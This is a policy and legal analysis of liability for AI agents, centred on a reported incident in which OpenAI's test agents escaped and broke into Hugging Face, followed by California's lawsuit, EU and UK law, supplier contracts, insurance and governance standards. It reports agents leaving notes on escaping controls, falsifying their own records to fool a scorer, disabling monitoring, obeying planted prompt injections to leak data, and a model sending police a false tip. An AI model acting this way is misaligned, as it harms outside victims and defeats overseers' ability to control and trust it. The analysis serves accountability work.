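In practice, the banned argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. OpenAI could not tell a California court that it is not liable because its agents chose to attack Hugging Face, but it could use much of the same evidence to argue that no reasonable laboratory would have expected them to. The law also does not affect claims under the CFAA, because a state law cannot remove the intent requirement from a federal statute. A company can still deny that part of the claim by saying that none of its employees intended the access.

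AB 316 is still useful against a weak excuse like Air Canada's. It covers both developers and deployers, so neither can avoid a claim by blaming the software, though each can still blame the other.

### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and states that software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, even if the maker was careful. The directive also covers the makers of components, which can include an AI model inside another company's product. This is close to Lior's view that developers should bear primary responsibility.

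The claimant has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either too difficult to prove. The maker normally has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer would struggle to use that defence for prompt injection, which researchers have studied for years.

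However, only natural persons can claim compensation, so the directive would not help a breached company like Hugging Face. For individuals, it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes.

If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person could therefore have a claim, but a person who lost a place in a fitness class probably would not. If the architecture practice were in the EU, its employees would probably recover nothing under the directive for the leaked salary list, because the agent copied the data without destroying it. They could seek compensation from the practice under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

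The directive covers only products that go on the market or into service after 9 December, so it does not apply to the summer's incidents. It also excludes free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Each member state implements the directive through its own legislation, so details may differ between countries.

The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine companies that break its rules, but does not give victims a general right to compensation. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on civil liability for AI. Axios reports that the EU has begun enforcing parts of the AI Act, while its stricter rules for high-risk systems are still to come.

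The AI Act's most relevant requirement for the July break-in is that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission. OpenAI told the office about the break-in, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. It is less clear whether it had to. The act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property but does not specifically mention break-ins. The act also generally exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model.

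The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of the Act's other requirements, including secure design and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duty began too late for the flaw that OpenAI's agents used in Artifactory, JFrog's package service, but it could now apply to a similar flaw.

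Like the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act does not itself provide compensation for victims. It may still help them claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, which requires courts to presume a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. A person who lost data through badly secured agent software could use a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act to invoke this presumption.

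### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

The UK's main hacking law is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI's conduct does not appear to meet this test. It adds that the act may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of breaking into other people's computers.

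Section 3 of the act covers recklessness, but with the same limitation as the American provision. A person can be guilty of recklessly impairing a computer only if they knew that what they were doing to it was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff knew they were running a hacking test on their own systems, but not that it had reached anyone else's.

Parliament could close the gap by making it an offence to recklessly release such a system. It would have to define recklessness carefully, because security researchers also build and test tools that can break into computers. Punishing every escape would discourage useful testing, but a law that required near certainty would rarely apply. A sensible compromise would be to punish a company that continues a test after learning that its agents have escaped.

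Victims in Britain can already sue in negligence, although English courts also restrict claims for purely financial loss. The focus on intention can put defenders at risk. Mishcon de Reya warns that companies taking security measures beyond their own systems may break laws written for malicious hackers. A security team that follows an agent back to another company's machine and copies the logs without permission intends to enter that machine, so the team could be easier to prosecute than the company that lost control of the agent.

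## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 under two state laws, one on unfair business practices and one on public nuisances. These laws are broader than the hacking laws, under which a prosecutor would have to find a person who meant to break in to convict the company. Bonta avoided that problem by using the broader laws.

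### From the break-in to court

Hugging Face decided not to sue for now, but a state can act without a complaint from the victim.

By 4 August, the day before OpenAI appeared at Black Hat to explain the break-in, 15 state attorneys general had written to the company. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that they demanded every record of the incident, including any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" on how to escape OpenAI's controls. They also told OpenAI not to punish employees who reported harmful conduct and to stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

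The letter could not force OpenAI to stop testing. The demand for records carried more legal weight, because a court could penalize a company that destroys evidence after such a warning. All 15 signatories are Republicans, although the Republican White House opposes new rules for AI.

Bonta, a Democrat, did not sign the letter. He announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up its own investigation of OpenAI and other developers. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

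### What the state alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations on "information and belief", meaning that the state believes them but has not yet proved them. The state mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI had called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can foresee something that has never happened before.

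| Allegation | What the public record shows | What the state still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | OpenAI and outside investigators broadly agree | Very little |
| OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped | OpenAI's technical report describes warnings in May, June and July | That a careful company would have stopped the tests |
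| OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing | OpenAI says it switched some off to measure what the models could do | That the remaining controls were inadequate |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | OpenAI has made public promises about safety | Which statements were misleading |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times | OpenAI has disclosed some other incidents | What counts as a loss of control, and how serious each one was |
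| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | OpenAI says it has cooperated | What OpenAI had to hand over and what it withheld |

The complaint understates the state's case on when OpenAI knew about the problem. The California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI's technical report is stronger evidence for the state, because the sighting in May suggests that people at OpenAI knew about the problem well before the break-in.

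According to the complaint, OpenAI gave Bonta's office the figure of more than 80 incidents. A company is unlikely to exaggerate such a number, so it is probably not too high, but it is hard to interpret without a definition of an incident. An agent that visits a forbidden website and an agent that breaks into a health database might each count once. Bonta seems to count the whole Hugging Face attack as one incident, since *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as calling it "only one of 80 known incidents".

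Bonta also says that when he subpoenaed OpenAI for details of every incident it knew about, the company sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI may have had lawful reasons to withhold some details, because a company can object that a subpoena is too broad or covers confidential legal advice. Until a court sees the subpoenas and the replies, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI obstructed the investigation or was negotiating in the usual way.

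The accusation that OpenAI's culture puts growth first is even harder to test. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated it in his newsletter on 22 November. Restarting the test on 7 July is consistent with the accusation, but that one decision does not establish a culture. Internal messages about why staff restarted the test would be better evidence.

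### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law is a consumer protection law, despite its name. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, explains that it is meant to stop companies from using unfair, unlawful or fraudulent practices. The state has to prove only one of the three:

- An unlawful practice breaks some other law. If the state relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act here, it would also have to prove the intentional access which that act requires.
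- An unfair practice does more harm than good, under one of the tests that California courts use. OpenAI can argue that testing dangerous abilities before release protects the public. The state can answer that OpenAI later ran the same kind of test without connecting it to Artifactory, so it could have had the benefit with less risk.
- A fraudulent practice is likely to mislead the public. The state does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive.

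The deception claim is narrower than the testing claim and may be easier to prove, because a court could compare OpenAI's public statements about its monitoring with its internal records. If OpenAI promised constant oversight of its experiments, as Bonta alleges, its admission that it had concentrated its monitoring elsewhere could weaken its defense.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community or a large number of people. Traditional examples are a blocked road and a factory that poisons a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a nuisance because it puts institutions, critical infrastructure and the public at risk.

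California has used this law against large companies before. In 2017, a state appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against paint manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The manufacturers' knowledge mattered in that case, which may be why Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's own report contains plenty of evidence that the company knew the test was dangerous, but none that it wanted the agents to break into another company.

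The comparison with lead paint also shows the weakness of the claim, because the paint was in a great many homes, while the break-in mainly affected one company. Most people with an internet connection have suffered no harm from OpenAI's tests, so the state will have to persuade a court that the risk itself is serious enough to be a nuisance. The other incidents matter because 80 losses of control suggest a continuing danger more strongly than one does. The Florida Attorney General has also called OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, but that lawsuit is over harm ChatGPT allegedly does to the people who use it.

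Under both laws, the court would judge what OpenAI's staff decided and what the company told the public, without having to work out what an agent intended or whether it can intend anything. AB 316 also stops OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Wells reports that Bonta said at his press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." Anscombe had made the same argument about Black Hat three months earlier, but Bonta can ask a judge to act on it.

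### Penalties and court orders

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The named defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to it. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI.

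The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Each violation drew a penalty of only $1,250, but the court counted individual misleading communications and found roughly 240,000 violations. The deception claim may therefore bring much larger penalties than the claim about the break-in.

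Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money that people and organisations lost and to give up profits from the practices he is challenging. Restitution would not be simple, because under the Unfair Competition Law it normally returns money that the defendant took in, and OpenAI received none of the money Hugging Face spent on repairs. Recovering profits would also be complicated, because most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never sold and that therefore earned no profits directly. Hugging Face would probably still need to bring its own case to recover its costs.

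A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money. OpenAI can relax the testing rules it announced in August whenever it likes, but if a judge ordered it to follow similar rules, breaking them could bring further penalties.

OpenAI can answer that it has already made the repairs, so there is nothing left for a court to order. Bonta cites later events in response. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It later published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing both findings, but they make it difficult to argue that the danger ended in July.

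Meanwhile, OpenAI can continue testing. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) compares the suit with California's treatment of Waymo. In November, the state's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo's driverless cars off freeways immediately. It could do this because driverless car companies need its permission to operate. AI developers don't need a permit to run hacking tests, so Bonta has to persuade a judge before he can stop OpenAI's.

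### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and set up a system for identifying and disclosing cases in which agents defy instructions. He also said that OpenAI would continue to share information with Bonta's office.

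The reports substantially weaken the charge of secrecy, since much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from them, but they do less to rebut the rest of the complaint. OpenAI's technical report covers the events around the Hugging Face break-in, while Bonta wants to know about all 80 losses of control. The independent report does not assess how the company's staff responded, which is the main subject of the lawsuit.

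OpenAI is right that other companies have lost control of their agents, which supports its complaint about California, but it is not the only company being sued. Four days before California filed its lawsuit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government website and that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

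The nonprofits' case is harder to win. Private claimants under this law must show that they lost money or property themselves, and they cannot collect civil penalties. The Irreplaceable Education Fund also goes much further than Bonta, arguing that developers have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". Bonta assumes that adequate safeguards are possible and that OpenAI failed to use them.

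Pointing to other laboratories could also damage OpenAI's defence. If every major developer had recognised the problem, OpenAI can hardly say that the break-in was unforeseeable. The argument is safer if the others recognised it only after July. There is some evidence that weak controls were normal in the industry, but a court can find that a whole industry has been careless. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

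### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California already has a law written for companies like OpenAI. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. But the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the reporting duty, as the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported, because the act defines such incidents narrowly. They are:

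- unauthorised access to a model's trained parameters, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

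Nobody died or was injured in the break-in, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest, because some agents falsified parts of their own records. But the state would have to show that the false records made a catastrophe materially more likely, and the agents were mainly trying to fool a test's scoring program.

The gap helps explain the argument over the subpoenas. If SB 53 had required developers to report every break-in by their agents, Bonta would not have needed a subpoena to learn about the most serious of the 80 incidents. A wider definition would also produce reports about trivial events, but legislators could limit it to cases where an agent enters someone else's system without permission.

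Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies. If those include the safety framework that SB 53 required it to publish, OpenAI may have broken the act even though it had no duty to report the break-in. The act allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the penalty Bonta is seeking. The first page of the complaint, however, cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws.

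### What a judgment could settle

The court had not ruled on any of the claims by early December, as far as public reporting shows. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI may not file its formal answer until mid-December or later. It will probably ask the judge to dismiss at least the nuisance claim before any trial.

If the case continues, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. It could then learn who advised on 27 June that the test did not have to stop, and who approved the restart on 7 July. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that lets the state add people or companies later. Florida has already asked a court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable in its ChatGPT case.

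The case could settle before a court answers those questions. OpenAI might agree to new safety rules without admitting that it broke the law. Other laboratories would probably study those rules closely, but no court would have decided whether a badly contained test is an unfair practice or a nuisance. Even a judgment from the San Francisco court would not bind other judges. Only a published appellate decision would, and it would bind only trial courts in California.

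For an ordinary deployer, the deception claim is the most relevant part of the case. If the architecture practice told clients that only staff could open their plans, and then gave an agent access to them, the statement could be misleading even if nothing leaked. A ruling against OpenAI would give deployers a reason to check such promises before connecting an agent. The nuisance claim matters little to a thirty-person firm whose mistakes affect a few dozen people.

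Because OpenAI was both developer and deployer, the case will not help a firm that deploys other companies' AI divide a loss with its suppliers. Unless they go to court themselves, the division will depend mostly on their contracts.

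## Contracts and insurance

When a company's AI agent causes a breach, the company usually pays first for investigators, lawyers and letters to the people affected. It can then try to recover the money from its AI supplier or an insurer. The supplier's contract usually caps what the supplier will pay, and whether an insurer pays depends on which policies the company holds and how they treat AI.

### The shared responsibility model

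Cloud computing companies divide security with their customers under the shared responsibility model. The provider secures the service, including its buildings, machines and software. The customer secures its own use of the service by deciding who has an account, what each account can open and which files are public. The provider is responsible if a flaw in its software lets one customer read another's files, but a clinic is responsible if it leaves a folder of medical records open to the internet. Early customers often assumed that Amazon was protecting their data, as Vellante and Case write in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026).

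This division works because each part has one owner and the customer's settings have predictable effects. Neither is true of an agent that works across several companies' systems. When the architecture practice's agent leaked the salary list, the storage and email services worked as designed. The practice had given the agent too much access but could not predict how the model would treat a particular email, and the developer could change the model's behaviour with an update.

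Vellante and Case want a new division of responsibility that also covers "who pays when it goes wrong". Suppliers' contracts already settle much of that question, mostly in the suppliers' favour.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic agree to pay for

Under the section on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers decide what access and instructions an agent gets, and are responsible for what it does and shares "on your behalf". They must also provide suitable oversight, including review of the agent's actions and messages. OpenAI therefore relies on its customers for human approval, a control that often failed in experiments.

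The words "on your behalf" are open to dispute. A customer could claim that an agent obeying an attacker's hidden text was not acting for the customer. OpenAI could reply that the customer chose what the agent could read and open.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no separate section on agents, but make the customer "responsible for all activity under its account" and for deciding where human review is appropriate. The table compares these terms with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's main business contract. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs if an outsider makes a claim against that party.

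| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | "As is", except that the service will broadly match its documentation | "As is" |
| Outsiders' claims the provider covers | Infringement of intellectual property | Infringement of intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Those related to its content, its applications or use that breaks the contract | Those related to data it supplied or prohibited use |
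| Cap on liability | The customer's payments over the previous 12 months | The customer's fees over the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Indemnities |

ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, from a site that monitors companies' terms, indicates that OpenAI still had a twelve-month cap in 2026.

The cap depends on what the customer pays for the service, however large the harm. If the architecture practice paid $30 a month for each of its thirty staff, it could recover at most $10,800. It might recover less, because both providers generally refuse to pay for indirect losses such as lost profits, and Anthropic also excludes lost data. Lost business is commonly the largest part of a cyber insurance claim, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). If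 OpenAI breaks its own security promises, the customer can claim indirect losses too, but the twelve-month cap still applies unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

The indemnities are less balanced than the cap. Neither provider promises to defend a customer whose agent breaks into someone else's computer or leaks personal data. The customer's own indemnity is uncapped under both contracts, and it could apply in such a case. If the practice's employees sued the model's developer over their leaked salaries, the developer could argue that the claim concerned data the practice had supplied and demand payment from the practice. Anthropic could not do this to the extent that the claim arose from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract.

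OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, which are early versions of features offered for testing. Both companies send most disputes with business customers to arbitration, which is usually private, so courts may publish few decisions on how to divide a loss between a developer and a deployer.

### Bargaining power and fault

A thirty-person practice has to accept these terms or go without the product. A bank that spends millions of dollars a year may be able to negotiate a higher cap. Caps based on a year's fees were common in business software long before anyone sold AI agents, so they do not show that AI companies consider their products unusually dangerous.

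Suppliers can reasonably argue that a company charging $30 a month cannot know whether a customer will connect its model to a lunch menu or a payroll, and that it would have to charge far more to insure every customer against every loss. But a low liability cap weakens the supplier's incentive to improve the model, and the customer cannot improve it. Suppliers can accept more risk when customers insist. They began to offer copyright indemnities in 2023, as lawsuits over training data multiplied. OpenAI and Anthropic now provide them without a cap.

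A liability cap limits what a supplier pays, whoever was to blame. Anthropic's cap applies even if the company was negligent and the loss was foreseeable. A supplier that pays $10,800 towards a large loss may therefore have caused most of it, and a customer that pays the rest has not admitted fault.

The contract also binds only the companies that agreed to it. The Australian who lost a place in a fitness class never accepted Anthropic's terms, and neither did the organisations that the company's models broke into during tests. They could sue for the full loss, though they would have to prove negligence or another legal claim.

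### Which insurance policy might pay

For years, insurers covered many losses involving AI because their policies did not mention it. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes how insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, in different ways for different kinds of policy.

| Policy | What it normally covers | How insurers treat AI |
|---|---|---|
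| Cyber | Investigation, recovery, lost business and legal claims after a security incident | Most still cover it, sometimes up to a low limit |
| Technology errors and omissions | Claims that a technology company's product or service failed | Some exclude AI outputs, while others cover a list of AI risks |
| General liability | Injury, damage to property, and harms such as libel | They can add standard exclusions for generative AI |
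| Directors and officers | Claims against managers over their decisions | Some exclude any claim connected with AI |

One failure can involve several of these policies, and how a claimant words a lawsuit may determine which one pays. In September the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss: payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms an outsider, and an outage at an important AI provider. According to Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, the two firms wrote that each involves different policies but did not specify which.

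The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to policies for products and completed work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", a description that fits nearly every AI agent used in offices.

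In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the scope of these exclusions. For example, a hardware shop's agent might give a customer wrong advice about which cleaning products are safe to mix, and the customer might be badly burned. If the agent made up the answer, the injury plainly arose out of generative AI. If the agent copied a mistake from the manufacturer's label, the connection is less clear. Many US courts require only a loose causal link to satisfy the words "arising out of", so the shop could lose its cover in both cases.

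These exclusions probably matter less for data breaches, because standard general liability policies already cover very little of the loss. Those policies do not treat electronic data as property, and many insurers added data breach exclusions years ago. Even without ISO's AI exclusions, the architecture practice would have needed a cyber policy for the leaked salary list.

The wider exclusions in management policies are more worrying for accountability. One from the insurer W.R. Berkley excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". If the practice's policy contained it and somebody sued the managing partner for letting staff connect agents without any check, the partner might have to pay for their own defence.

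The number of policies that contain AI exclusions is unclear. State regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. But insurers might not use the exclusions even when they have permission. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the ones it had requested, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. A co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would adopt the ISO wording immediately, but Testudo sells cover to companies that lose theirs. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* is more cautious and describes CG 40 47 as "beginning to appear" on policies.

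### How cyber insurers treat agents

Cyber insurers are mostly explaining how their existing policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. QBE, for example, told Reuters that it still covers ordinary cyber incidents that AI contributed to. Its global head of cyber, Serene Davis, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk".

That approach works well when an outsider uses AI to break in, but less well when a company's own agent does the damage, because most cyber policies require a security event, such as unauthorised access. If an agent deletes files using valid credentials, that may not count. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) gives the example of PocketOS, almost certainly the company whose database deletion Ben Hanson described at Black Hat. There was no attacker, so PocketOS might have had no insured event to claim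 for.

The architecture practice would have a better claim, since an outsider planted the instruction that caused the leak. Its insurer could still object that nobody had entered the practice's systems without permission. Before buying the policy, the practice should ask whether the insurer would pay if an agent misused access that the practice had given it.

Insurers are also discussing narrower exclusions. Claims Journal reports that one would remove cover when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber loss. Policies that mention AI may also pay less than their headline limit. Salangsang describes a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

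### Why insurers fear one model failing everywhere

Insurers have little data on past AI losses to help them set prices, and they find the systems hard to understand. But they most fear that many customers will make claims at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a one per cent chance of losing $1 million to an AI agent's failure in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will seldom see more than 130. It can set premiums to cover that. Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, which fails for all of them at once, on average once a century. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the model fails. Munich Re estimates that the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion last year.

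The figures in this example are invented, but an executive at the insurance broker Aon has made the same point. Salangsang reports that the executive believes the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error.

Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, reports a warning from Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that separate AI systems may share data, design or decision logic, and so fail in similar ways. The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, so it shows what insurers fear rather than how often such failures happen. The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues gives the fear some support, since no developer's model resisted every prompt injection.

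The Zurich study suggests that governments may have to share the largest losses with insurers, as some do for terrorism and natural disasters. Taxpayers would then carry part of a risk that developers and deployers created.

### An invented example of who pays

In a hypothetical case, a property management company uses an AI agent to answer its tenants. The agent follows an instruction in a planted email and sends out the tenants' bank details. Investigation, legal claims and repairs cost $2 million. The AI supplier's liability is capped at $120,000, the amount the company paid it over the previous 12 months. The only insurance policy that would otherwise have covered the loss excludes anything connected with AI.

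Even if the supplier pays the full $120,000, the company has to cover the other $1.88 million, or 94 per cent of the loss. Each later row in the table changes only one term. For simplicity, the company pays no deductible, the part of a loss that a customer bears before its insurer pays.

| Change | Supplier pays | Insurer pays | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | $0 | $1.88 million |
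| The cap is three years' fees | $360,000 | $0 | $1.64 million |
| The policy covers AI up to $500,000 | $120,000 | $500,000 | $1.38 million |
| The policy covers AI up to $5 million | $120,000 | $1.88 million | $0 |

The insurance makes more difference than the cap. To match the benefit of $500,000 of AI cover, the company would need a cap of more than five years' fees, which few suppliers would offer a customer of its size.

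The outcome could also be worse than in the first row. If an arbitrator found that the supplier had neither broken the contract nor been negligent, the supplier would pay nothing and the company would owe the full $2 million. If the company could not pay, it might go bankrupt and leave its tenants with part of the loss.

### Insurers as a source of safety standards

Insurers could reduce these losses as well as pay for them. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends that they repeat their approach to cyber insurance. Applicants for a cyber policy must complete a long questionnaire about their security, and those with good safeguards pay less. An insurer could likewise charge less for an agent with its own identity, narrow permissions and separate backups. The insurer would have a strong reason to choose controls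 that work, because it would pay when they failed.

Insurers would need a common standard to do this cheaply across thousands of customers. According to Asia Insurance Review, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla cite ISO 27001, an international information security standard, as a model but acknowledge that AI standards are still developing.

The market does not yet put much of this pressure on AI companies. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask how a customer controls its agents. Testudo covers companies that use generative AI, but Independent Agent reports that Testudo's policy will not involve "invasive, time-consuming audits" and that Testudo will not yet insure the developers who train the models. If an insurer relies on a questionnaire without an audit, a customer can easily claim controls it does not have.

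Insurers may ask better questions once they have paid more claims. Salangsang writes that it took a decade of claims to settle what the first cyber policies meant, and that policy wording on AI is only in its second year.

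## Standards and proposed rules for assigning responsibility

Contracts and insurance mostly determine who pays for an agent's failure. In SiliconANGLE, Vellante and Case argue that companies also need to settle who can do what, who can stop it and who can prove what happened. Companies have to do this before a failure, because nobody can recover a log that the software never kept. Over the past year or so, governments and security organisations have published a good deal of advice on how to do it, and they largely agree on the steps.

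### How to trace an agent's action to a person

A company first needs a list of its agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that one central system issue and track every agent's identity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA and its partners in five countries released jointly in May, goes further. It advises companies to compare the list regularly with the agents actually running, and to refuse access to any agent that is not on it. If an employee then tries to connect an unlisted agent to the customer database, the agent cannot log in. The check does not stop an employee from pasting customer data into a personal chatbot account, because the chatbot never has to log in to the company's systems.

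Each agent on the list needs an owner who can explain its purpose and decides what it may access. IMDA lets companies tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, but only a person can be accountable in practice. A supervising agent needs its own owner, and in a large department, everyone may assume someone else is watching the agent. If the owner leaves, the company should suspend the agent's access until someone else accepts responsibility for it.

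The owner can share the work with others. In IMDA's illustration, senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security staff set the minimum protections, and users report problems. The accounting firm PwC divides the work similarly in Singapore for an agent that drafts reports. A "use case owner" stays accountable for how staff use the agent, while a separate team designs and monitors it.

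The agent also needs its own identity, as IANS reported from Black Hat. *Back to the Future*, an August blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly share their own passwords with agents instead. NIST wants every agent to have a unique identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. IMDA would also record the capacity in which the agent acted, since the same agent may run a report on its own at night and carry out an employee's request in the morning.

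Permissions should cover one task and then expire. NIST warns against long-lived access tokens because many of them work for anyone who obtains them. Agents carry them from service to service, and people often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. A technique called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who steals only the token cannot use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens.

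Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, applies this idea strictly to its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may pay out in total. The agent never receives the salaries or bank details themselves, which stay in a separate secure part of the system. This description comes from Terminal 3, which sells data privacy technology.

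A log entry that names only the agent does not identify a person. A useful entry links the action to the request the agent was working on, who made that request, the permission the agent used, and who granted it. CISA and its partners recommend keeping logs where agents cannot change them and having a person review any deletion request before it is carried out. This precaution is reasonable because some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of their own records.

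The agencies warn that logs are long and repetitive, and that the same instruction can lead an agent to act differently on different occasions. IMDA adds that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. Even with a complete log, it is therefore easier to prove who authorised an action than why the agent took it.

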